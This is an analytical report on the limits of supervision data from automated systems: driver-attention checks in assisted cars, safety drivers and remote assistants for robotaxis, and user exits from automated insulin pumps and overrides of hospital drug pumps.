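Estimates for rare behaviour are even less stable. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that after a month, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues later analysed an updated version of the same group's data and put the odds at 17 times as high, but that estimate was based on less than four minutes of hands-free driving and had a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 88.

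The heavy distraction among drivers with both updates is also hard to explain. The first update made the automatic steering available more continuously, which could have encouraged people to rely on it. The second added more urgent warnings. But the researchers had also changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits, and had recruited these drivers by their highway mileage. Reagan said the team couldn't be sure the software was responsible. Operational data from customers' cars have the same problem whenever an update arrives partway through the record.

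### Learning to satisfy the check

In the study of new Autopilot users, reminders became more frequent over the month and escalations rarer. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, give the details that explain how both could happen while attention got worse. The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles. At the time, Autopilot inferred that hands were on the wheel from slight turning forces, and responded in stages if it detected none:

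1. The screen showed a message and a flashing blue light, usually for up to 15 seconds.
2. The icon turned red and a tone sounded.
3. After two more tones and then a continuous one, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Drivers ended 98% of the reminders during the silent first stage. They usually nudged the wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or another part of the body. In 554 cases they turned a dial on the steering wheel instead. Neither action required them to look at the road.

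The usual reason for a reminder also changed during the month. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week this had fallen to 43%. The overall rate of first-stage reminders rose only from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. But if the events with usable video are typical, reminders to drivers whose hands were off the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. Tesla could have seen the overall increase in its telemetry, but it would have needed video to tell how many of these drivers had their hands off the wheel.

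Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put their hands back on the wheel in both the first and last weeks, but by the last week they took them off again about a second sooner. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 80% of drivers are attentive, and that 90% of attentive drivers and 30% of inattentive drivers pass the check. A driver who passes then has a 92% chance of being attentive. Once inattentive drivers learn the trick and 90% of them pass too, that chance falls to 80%, the same as without the check, so passing no longer provides any information about attention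 even though the check still works as designed.

The same thing can happen with cameras. In *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, 2026), Gershon describes "check behaviors", brief glances or touches that satisfy a monitor without fully restoring attention. A glance of a fifth of a second could reset Ford's glance timer, so check behaviors could easily satisfy it.

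A check on drivers' attention may still limit lapses after it stops being a useful measure of attention. Autopilot's reminders interrupted long lapses, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues suggest that systems could escalate faster for drivers who keep triggering reminders, though they haven't tested this. To find out whether this makes drivers more attentive, a manufacturer would need a second measure that triggers no alerts, so that drivers have no reason to learn to satisfy it. The MIT cameras provided such a measure because Autopilot did not use them.

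### How far the recordings can be trusted

Volunteers for these studies are unlikely to be typical drivers. MIT's Super Cruise study excluded anyone with a police-reported crash or at least two traffic convictions in the past year. Most of BATON's drivers use openpilot, open-source software that people add to their own cars. In that dataset, 96% of the changes of control come from one setup that combines openpilot steering with the car's own cruise control. Drivers also know about the cameras and may behave better because of them. If so, the studies underestimate inattention, but the cameras can't strongly affect every driver, since one was locked out of Autopilot 12 times in a month.

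That driver accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts, so the apparent success of lockouts may largely reflect one person's behavior. Even thousands of events from a few drivers don't show how other drivers behave. BATON has a similar problem on a larger scale, as five of the 150 drivers in its test data supplied 31% of the hours and 80 supplied less than half an hour each.

Video was also least reliable for the most serious events. Because of darkness, sunglasses and other problems, the Autopilot researchers couldn't code the driver's gaze in about a third of first-stage reminders, 58% of escalated ones and 11 of the 16 lockouts. They also examined only the time around each reminder, so they can't say how attention changed over whole trips.

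These studies' percentages also should not be applied to current cars, because the systems they recorded are older. The Autopilot study covered software from 2021 and 2022, which did not use the cabin camera to check attention, and the Volvo and Super Cruise recordings are older still. Drivers' tendency to learn a system's limits probably has not changed, though.

The evidence is weakest on how glances relate to crashes. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that longer lapses of attention raise the risk of a crash, and think this is likely true of partial automation too. But the size of the effect may differ, since a short lapse could matter less when the car is steering itself, or more if the driver then needs time to work out what the car is doing. IIHS acknowledges that the safety effect of the change in Autopilot users' behavior is hard to measure, because shorter lapses should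 help but very frequent ones may leave little attention in between.

The San Antonio driver had his eyes on the road for between a third and just over half of his last 30 seconds. Super Cruise drivers directed 83% of their glances at the road in the five seconds before a disengagement. The comparison suggests he was unusually inattentive, but a five-second average doesn't show how often ordinary drivers look away as much as he did over 30 seconds.

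To find out how dangerous such half-minutes are, researchers could compare the 30 seconds before each crash with ordinary periods on similar roads at similar speeds. If drivers had looked away for at least half the time before 40% of crashes, but in only 10% of the ordinary periods, the odds of a crash would be about six times as high when drivers looked away that much. Ford may already have some of the necessary data, because one of its telemetry programmes records changes of gaze from a random sample of cars. Ford would first have to deal with a flaw in the software, which tends to record drivers as watching the road when they are looking at a phone held above the steering wheel.

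## Driverless taxis: safety drivers, disengagements and remote help

Companies that test driverless cars usually begin with a paid safety driver, who watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. Because these companies choose, train and film their safety drivers, they should know much more about how attentive those drivers are than Ford or Tesla knows about its customers. After a company removes the safety driver, the human role moves to remote assistants in an office, who answer requests from many cars in turn.

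### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with one operator behind the wheel hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's driving log with cabin video, a log from the tablet that operators used to note events, and records from a video-streaming service.

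The driving log shows that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the class, it discarded her movement history, so it could not predict her path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could cause a violent and unnecessary stop. During that second the car relied on the operator but did not alert her. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

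Cabin video showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

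The bottom of the console was outside the camera's view, so the video could not show what she was looking at. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its log shows she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and streaming records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

The safety driver would have looked better in a log of disengagements. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, noted the event on the tablet and switched the automation back on, as Uber had trained her to do.

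Uber could have discovered the problem from its cabin video, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed it. The company could not say how often they did, because it kept a record only when a check found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Without the total number of checks, nobody can tell whether phone use was common. Even the rate of violations per check would not have represented ordinary shifts, because most checks followed a report of a possible violation.

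Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's video. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, no colleague had reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. A second person in the car might have noticed a problem, but Uber had stopped assigning one about five months before the crash.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The old cameras had recorded much the same behaviour, but supervisors saw it only if they chose to check the footage.

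### Why miles per disengagement misleads

California has collected the best-known public data on safety drivers. Its rules have required companies that test automated cars to report their mileage and disengagements every year. A disengagement counts only if the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over immediately, so the reports can leave out other times when automated control ended. Companies must also describe the cause, the type of road and whether the driver or the system ended the automated mode.

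Journalists and investors often rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. In the reports for 2019, Baidu drove about 18,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 13,000. But Baidu had only six disengagements, and three more would have put it behind Waymo.

Differences in routes can distort the ranking even when there are many disengagements. Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in a busy city and every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. If one company does 90% of its testing in the city and the other does 90% in the suburbs, they will report about 1,100 and 6,900 miles per disengagement, and the second company's software will appear to be six times as good.

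Companies also have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Uber's tablet let operators label a takeover "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if the car was just behaving oddly. A company that wants a good ranking has a reason to prefer the milder label. It may also be tempted to discourage takeovers, which would be worse, because a good safety driver takes over before being certain it's necessary.

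The reports also omit much of the driving that now matters most, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does not require disengagement reports for driving under a deployment permit, which companies need to offer their cars to the public beyond testing. The DMV counted more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. By February 2026, Waymo was covering more than 4 million driverless miles a week across the United States.

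The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, and announced the final rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, the new measures include system failures, hard braking and immobilisations (when a car gets stuck). The rules also set standards for remote staff. Inside Global Tech reports that robotaxis must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

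These measures depend less on a safety driver's judgement and also apply to cars with no driver. They still need context, since hard braking may mean the car detected a hazard late or that it responded well to a child running into the road.

### The failures that people prevented

Philip Koopman, who doubted the evidence for Tesla's Autopilot recall, has described a more basic problem with records from supervised driving. They contain fewer failures than the machine would have produced alone, because people correct its mistakes and keep it out of situations they expect it to handle badly.

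Suppose the software would cause 20 collisions in a million miles, and safety drivers prevent 19 of them. The crash record then shows one collision, but a company that removed the drivers should expect 20. The disengagement log might include the 19 interventions without showing which disengagements prevented a collision. It would not include the times when a driver saw a confusing junction ahead and drove through it manually.

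Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Over 18 months of testing in five locations, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. These figures are less reassuring than they look. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from a crosswalk, which the software could not anticipate. Presumably the operators or the pedestrians prevented many of those encounters from becoming collisions.

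Engineers can simulate what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened, but the results depend on the simulation's assumptions. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements to test whether the car's original emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, would have helped. The simulated car avoided her in 17 versions and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

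Nobody in a driverless car can brake, so human intervention hides much less of the automation's failures. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. Remote assistants may still hide other failures by resolving them, such as when a car gets stuck or misreads a road closure.

### What remote assistants do

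In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied along with May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

Waymo's account is the most detailed:

1. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could proceed on its own.
2. The system assigns the request to an available assistant with the right certification. The task may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle.
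3. The car keeps control while it waits, and usually resolves the question before the assistant answers.
4. If an answer arrives, the car can use it or reject it. The assistant then returns to the pool.

A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

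Most of the companies say their staff cannot drive the cars. The table combines information from the companies' letters with the delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
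| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Worst case 333 ms |

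Waymo also has a tool that lets certain staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

### Four measures of remote help

Requests per mile would show how often the cars need people, but all seven companies declined to disclose the figure. Waymo called it a trade secret and said only that the rate had fallen. It also argued that the number would reveal little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the number alone, but Waymo could report requests, answers and changes to the car's plan separately.

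Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better software. The share could also have fallen because other requests became more common, so it does not show how much less help the cars need.

Waiting time matters because a stopped car can block traffic or strand its passenger. Markey's office focused on network delay, which is critical when someone steers the car remotely. When a remote assistant gives advice instead, the wait also includes the time they need to look at the scene and decide. Waymo says the whole process takes "a matter of seconds", so the extra tenth of a second from its overseas centres is probably a small part of the wait.

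Averages can also hide the longest waits, which occur when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but a spike in requests for help created a backlog. The company acknowledged that the resulting delays had added to congestion.

Staff workload helps explain such backlogs. Waymo told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. If each answer takes 30 seconds and 500 cars request help at once, the last cars will wait four minutes.

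The staffing figure also puts a rough limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than 11 seconds per mile over 4 million miles. If each request takes 30 seconds, assistants handle one about every 6 miles if they are busy half the time, or every 28 miles if they are busy a tenth of the time. Both rates are compatible with what Waymo disclosed, so the number of staff is a poor guide to how often the cars request help.

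Wrong advice is the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to work out what the right answer was. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, and suspends their certification after mistakes. Handling time needs care as a measure, because a quick wrong answer improves the average. Tesla audits a random selection of cases. May Mobility records assistants' screens during shifts, which should help reviewers see what an assistant saw.

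### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

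In this case the car had stopped correctly, but the person's answer led it to break the law. A simple log could still record the episode as a success, because the car made one request, received one answer and moved on. The bus's cameras filmed the cars that passed it, and the school district reported the incident. This outside record is valuable because it does not depend on the company noticing its own mistake.

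All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cited the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The office also asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether network delay contributed. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot explain the mistake. The preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant answered "No". Four human drivers had passed the bus since the Waymo stopped, which may have made the scene more confusing.

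Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also announced plans for a bill that would set rules on network delay, staff qualifications and reporting.

### The November freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. One had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market.

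It is not clear whether human advice played any part. Waymo says it logs every interaction between a remote assistant and a car, so it should be able to tell whether each car requested help, what answer it received and whether it followed that answer. The DMV could ask for those records before it lifts the restriction. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

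A car requests help when its software detects ambiguity, so remote-assistance data may contain no sign of trouble that the software missed. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not request help, just as Uber's software detected no emergency in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact. A falling request rate could therefore mean that the software has improved or that it has become overconfident. To tell these apart, a company could check how often its cars had requested help before incidents that police, road crews or other drivers reported.

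Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). If those specialists supervise from the driver's seat, Koopman's filter will also apply to the new test records.

### A safety performance indicator for remote help

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, offers a way to decide which of these measures matter. A company following the standard produces a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe. Each safety performance indicator tests a particular claim in that argument. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the company has evidence that the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt, and must correct the system or revise the argument.

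Average handling time is not a safety performance indicator unless some safety claim depends on it. An indicator based on the Austin case could work like this, with invented numbers:

- **Claim:** Remote assistants almost never tell a car that a school bus's signals are off when they are on.
- **Measurement:** The share of "No" answers among questions about buses whose signals were on.
- **Threshold:** One in 1,000.
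- **Evidence:** Reviewers who have not seen the original answers check the video from a random sample of questions.

Suppose the sample contains 4,000 questions about buses with active signals, and assistants wrongly answered "No" to ten. The rate is 2.5 per 1,000, so the claim fails. If the company added 16,000 questions about buses with their signals off to the denominator, the same ten errors would give a rate of 0.5 per 1,000, which is below the threshold.

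The company would need another indicator to support its claim that cars reject dangerous advice. It could measure how often cars obey wrong answers to simulated requests, which would put no children at risk.

### Britain's planned monitoring

UL 4600 leaves most of this monitoring to the company, but Britain plans to give the government a larger role. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation, and a company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A service with nobody on board to take over also needs a licensed operator.

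The Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road and to publish reports. The government must assess the vehicles against safety principles, which must be designed to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This comparison is hard to make from ordinary crash statistics because they include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a vehicle could do better than the average and still fall short of the standard.

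The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Detailed regulations will determine what data companies must supply. If companies must report requests for remote help and wrong answers to them, the regulator could see the figures that all seven American companies withheld from Markey. The Act makes it an offence for companies to give the regulator false safety information or, in some circumstances, to withhold it. The public might still not see each company's figures, because the duty to publish concerns the vehicles' general performance.

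## Automated insulin pumps: why users leave automatic mode

Robotaxi companies hire and train the people who help their cars, but an automated insulin pump depends on the patient, who has to help it several times a day and can switch the automation off.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can lower it enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness. In September 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system that continuously adjusts insulin to the patient's glucose. It is called a hybrid closed loop because it automates only part of insulin delivery.

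### How the pump and the user share the work

According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2018), a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading to the pump every five minutes. In Auto Mode, the pump's algorithm raises or lowers the background supply of insulin, aiming for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL.

The user has to do the rest:

- estimate the carbohydrates in each meal and deliver a dose to cover them
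- prick a finger to calibrate the sensor at least every 12 hours, and preferably four times a day
- decide whether to accept the extra doses that the pump recommends when glucose is high
- respond to alarms and replace the sensor every seven days

If something goes wrong, the pump leaves Auto Mode in stages:

1. It detects a problem, such as missing sensor readings, a sensor that disagrees with a finger test, or unusually high or low insulin delivery.
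2. It switches to a fixed rate, called Safe Basal, and prompts the user to act.
3. If the problem continues for 90 minutes, it changes to Manual Mode and stops adjusting the background insulin towards the target.

### What an upload contains

The pump stores 90 days of history, which users can upload to Medtronic's CareLink software. A clinic can then see the glucose readings, alarms, insulin doses, carbohydrate entries and time in each mode.

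The log also records a reason for each exit from automatic mode. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of a later Medtronic algorithm, the most common reasons included "Auto Mode disabled by user" and "Timeout from Safe Basal—No Calibration". The second label shows that the user did not calibrate the sensor in time, but not whether they were asleep, sitting an exam or tired of finger pricks.

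Even the figure for time in automatic mode depends on whether analysts count Safe Basal, in which the pump delivers insulin at a fixed rate. In the FDA's trial data for children, the algorithm was adjusting insulin 71.9% of the time, and the pump was in Safe Basal for another 6.6%. Counting both gives 78.5%.

### Clinics found what the trials had missed

Two trials supported the 670G's approval, first for people aged 14 and over and later for children aged 7 to 13. Almost all participants finished the trials. Several clinics then followed patients who started the system as part of ordinary care.

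Lal, Basina and colleagues at Stanford followed 79 people in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019). *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (2020) covers 92 children and young adults, and Berget later reported twelve-month results for a similar group. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) describes 83 patients at Boston Children's Hospital.

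| Group | People | Follow-up | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval trial, ages 14–75 | 124 | 3 months | 1 person withdrew |
| Approval trial, ages 7–13 | 105 | 3 months | Nobody withdrew |
| Boston clinic, ages 6–25 | 83 | Several months | 19% |
| Stanford clinic, ages 9–61 | 79 | 12 months | 28% by month 3, 33% at month 12 |
| Youth, average age 15.7 | 92 | 6 months | 30% |
| Berget's youth follow-up | About 94 | 12 months | 49% |

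The trial and clinic figures do not measure quite the same thing. Trial participants could stay enrolled while using Manual Mode, and the children used it 21.5% of the time, despite instructions to use Auto Mode throughout. But the clinics also found that Auto Mode use fell. Among the 92 young people, it averaged 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% in the sixth.

The trials differed from ordinary care in at least three ways. First, they chose people who were likely to cope. According to FDA's *MiniMed 670G System*, participants in the first trial needed more than six months' experience with a pump, a companion in the same building at night, a willingness to test their blood at least four times a day, and an HbA1c below 10%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, and a higher value means worse control. It averaged 7.4% in the first trial and 7.9%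 in the children's trial, compared with 8.8% among the 92 young people.

That difference matters because the patients with the highest HbA1c, who had the most to gain, were also the most likely to stop. *Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020), which examines the same 92 patients, found that the odds of stopping were 2.7 times as high for each additional percentage point of HbA1c.

Trial participants also had more supervision. In the first trial, they had to upload their data daily for two weeks after starting Auto Mode so that Medtronic could monitor them remotely.

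Finally, the trials were short. Of the 28 young people who stopped, 64% did so between the third and sixth months, after a three-month trial would have ended. But trial length can't be the whole explanation, since 28% of the Stanford patients had stopped by month three.

### Why people stopped

At Stanford, 16 of the 26 people who were not using Auto Mode at twelve months cited problems with the sensor. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. The young people who stopped rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time needed to make the system work as its worst features. In Boston, patients complained about calibrations and about the pump forcing them out of automatic mode.

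These answers fit the design of the system, in which a user who missed a calibration could lose automatic mode and then had to do more work to restore it. Many users presumably understood the pump well and decided that automatic mode wasn't worth the trouble.

Users who left Auto Mode may have missed out on better glucose control. Among the 92 young people, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, known as time in range, rose from 50.7% to 56.9% over six months. People who used Auto Mode more also had lower HbA1c. The extra automation may not have caused the whole difference, because people who calibrate on schedule may also enter meals more carefully.

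Use of automatic mode also varied with age. In a US study of 276 people with the 670G, reported by the limbic, adults aged 26 to 49 used automatic mode 79% of the time and those aged 60 or over used it 85% of the time, with no decline over a year. Use was 71% among children and among young adults, and it fell in both groups. An average across all users would depend heavily on how many teenagers were in the sample.

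Use of automatic mode can also decline without users stopping altogether. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports that average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, but only six of 71 children had stopped by then. A clinic that counted only the people who stopped would have missed most of this decline.

### Later pumps made fewer demands

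Medtronic's next system, the 780G, can deliver correction doses without user confirmation and offers more choice of glucose target. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared the 780G's algorithm with the 670G's in adolescents and young adults. The newer algorithm kept glucose in range for longer and produced fewer alerts, with a similar amount of low glucose.

Exits became uncommon with the newer algorithm. Participants in its trial spent more than 94% of their time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits a week among the first 4,120 users; they initiated 0.5 of these and the system initiated 0.4. These users still pricked their fingers 3.4 times a day.

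A new sensor then removed the need for routine calibration. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* covers about 36,300 customers who used the sensor between September 2021 and December 2022. They tested their blood about once a day and left automatic mode about 0.1 times a day. Finger pricks had clearly fallen, but the figure for exits is too rounded to show whether they had fallen further.

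Some of the improvement came from changing the rules that force users out of automatic mode. A researcher quoted in The Hospitalist said regulators originally saw forced exits as a safety feature because they considered ordinary manual treatment safe. Regulators later accepted that automated dosing was generally safer and allowed the new system "to have fewer rules".

Exits may therefore have fallen partly because the newer pump keeps dosing in situations where the old one would have stopped. Ruling out harm requires data on glucose and injuries. The trial of the newer algorithm recorded no severe low glucose after the automation was switched on, which is reassuring, but the whole study covered only about 55 person-years.

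Training can also reduce exits. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* followed children who received training as they moved from injections to a hybrid closed loop. Their exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 a week in the third month. The study had no comparison group without the training, so some of the drop may be due to practice.

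### When almost everyone stays in automatic mode

In studies from 2025 and 2026, the typical user of Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump from another company, spent nearly all of the time in automatic mode. The median was 99% in *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, 98% after a year in *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, which followed about 100 people, and 97% over three months in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*.

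Glucose control also improved in the first of these studies, where time in range rose by a median of 16 percentage points. The gain was 27 points for people who started with the highest HbA1c and 4 points for those with the lowest. The share of people who met the usual target of more than 70% time in range rose from 13% to 35%.

About two thirds of these users still missed the target, although the typical user was in automatic mode nearly all the time. With the 670G, time in automatic mode distinguished users who were coping from those who were struggling. It can no longer do that when nearly everyone spends more than 90% of the time in automatic mode, so a clinic needs to look at something else, such as how many meal doses a patient gives. The study of newly diagnosed children recorded how often families overrode the dose the pump calculated, with medians between 2% and 4% depending on age.

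### Hospital staff who override drug pumps

Hospitals have much larger collections of override data. A "smart" infusion pump checks the dose a nurse enters against a library of limits for each drug. The nurse can override a soft limit, but a hard limit requires changing the dose or turning off the checking software.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. They work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Staff overrode 96.4% of the 3.8 million warnings they could override.

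Staff heeded about 36 of every 1,000 warnings, but this figure, like a driver's intervention rate, does not show how many real problems they missed. If only those 36 warnings identified real mistakes, staff missed none and the problem is the false warnings, but if 136 did, staff missed 100 real mistakes.

Needless warnings can also cause bad practice, since people who see hundreds of them may stop reading them. The Baxter data contain some evidence that many warnings were needless. Staff overrode 97.8% of the warnings about a large change in the infusion rate, compared with 92.9% of those about soft limits. Nurses often change the rate deliberately as a patient responds to a drug, so they would expect many of these warnings. But the data do not include the drug, the patient's condition or the nurse's reason, and Souza and colleagues could not judge which overrides were appropriate.

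The study counts a "good catch" whenever staff reprogram the pump after a warning, and reports about one for every 34.5 infusions. But 68% of these came from hard limits, which staff could not override. Counting only the warnings they could have dismissed gives about one change for every 97 infusions.

A high override rate is also a poor reason to remove the warnings altogether. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusions in newborns and infants. Staff overrode 79% of the warnings about soft maximum doses, but they changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such warnings. Hard limits stopped another 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Most of the alerts came from 17% of infusions, so a hospital could start by reviewing the limits for those infusions. Pharmacists could check a random sample of overridden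 warnings against the patients' records, without knowing what the nurse had decided.

### People who stop using a pump also stop uploading

Hospital pumps keep recording whether or not nurses like them. A patient who gives up on an insulin pump disappears from the data.

The Endocrine Society's *Medtronic MiniMed 670G insulin pump allows "excellent" blood glucose control* (2020) describes a Medtronic-funded analysis of 118,737 people who had uploaded data from the 670G. Their time in range was 71.3%, and Medtronic's chief medical officer for diabetes concluded that real-world results mirrored those of the trials. The clinics had found quite different results. More than 180,000 Americans were using the system, so the analysis left out perhaps a third of users, and people who had stopped early could contribute little data.

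Medtronic also compared the same 51,254 people in both modes. Their time in range was 60.9% in Manual Mode and 69.9% in Auto Mode. Using the same people makes this a better comparison, but it may still overstate the benefit of automation, since people could have been in Manual Mode because they were ill or the sensor was failing.

The study of 92 young people gives an idea of how much the missing users could affect the results. If its average of 51.2% use in month six includes the 28 who had stopped, each with less than 10% use, the other 64 must have averaged about 70%. In a database containing only those 64, use would appear to have risen from the whole group's 65.5% in month one, when it had actually fallen.

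When people stop sending data, researchers sometimes can't tell whether they have also stopped using the system. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, a study of open-source software for automated insulin dosing, 77 of 558 participants stopped sending data within six months. Fifteen of them said they had stopped using the system. The other 62 may or may not have stopped, so the share who did could be between 3% and 14%.

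Recent studies still exclude some of the people who struggle most:

- *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* enrolled 80 young people and left out the four who went back to injections.
- *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* excluded 17 of 114 users because they wore the sensor too little or had incomplete reports.
- Fisker, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Performance of Two Systems for Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults*, included only people whose sensor was active at least 85% of the time.

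Such rules are reasonable because a few scattered readings can't give a reliable figure for time in range. But average sensor use in Berget's group fell from 78% in the first month to 55% in the twelfth. A 70% minimum, like the one in the study of older adults, would have included a person with average use in the first month but excluded them by the twelfth. Researchers could make the analysis fairer by starting with everyone who received a pump, reporting how many are missing at each date, and phoning the missing users to ask why.

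Records of exits from automatic mode omit people who never start using it. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* cites a diverse group of adults in which 31% never switched the automation on. It also suggests that clinics could check their data for low use and frequent exits in the first one to three months, which may identify people who need help before they give up.

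### Meals and motives

An upload contains the carbohydrates a user entered, which may differ from what the user ate. If glucose rises with no meal entry, the user may have forgotten a dose or be ill, or the tube may be blocked. A user who wants more insulin than the pump recommends can also enter a meal they didn't eat.

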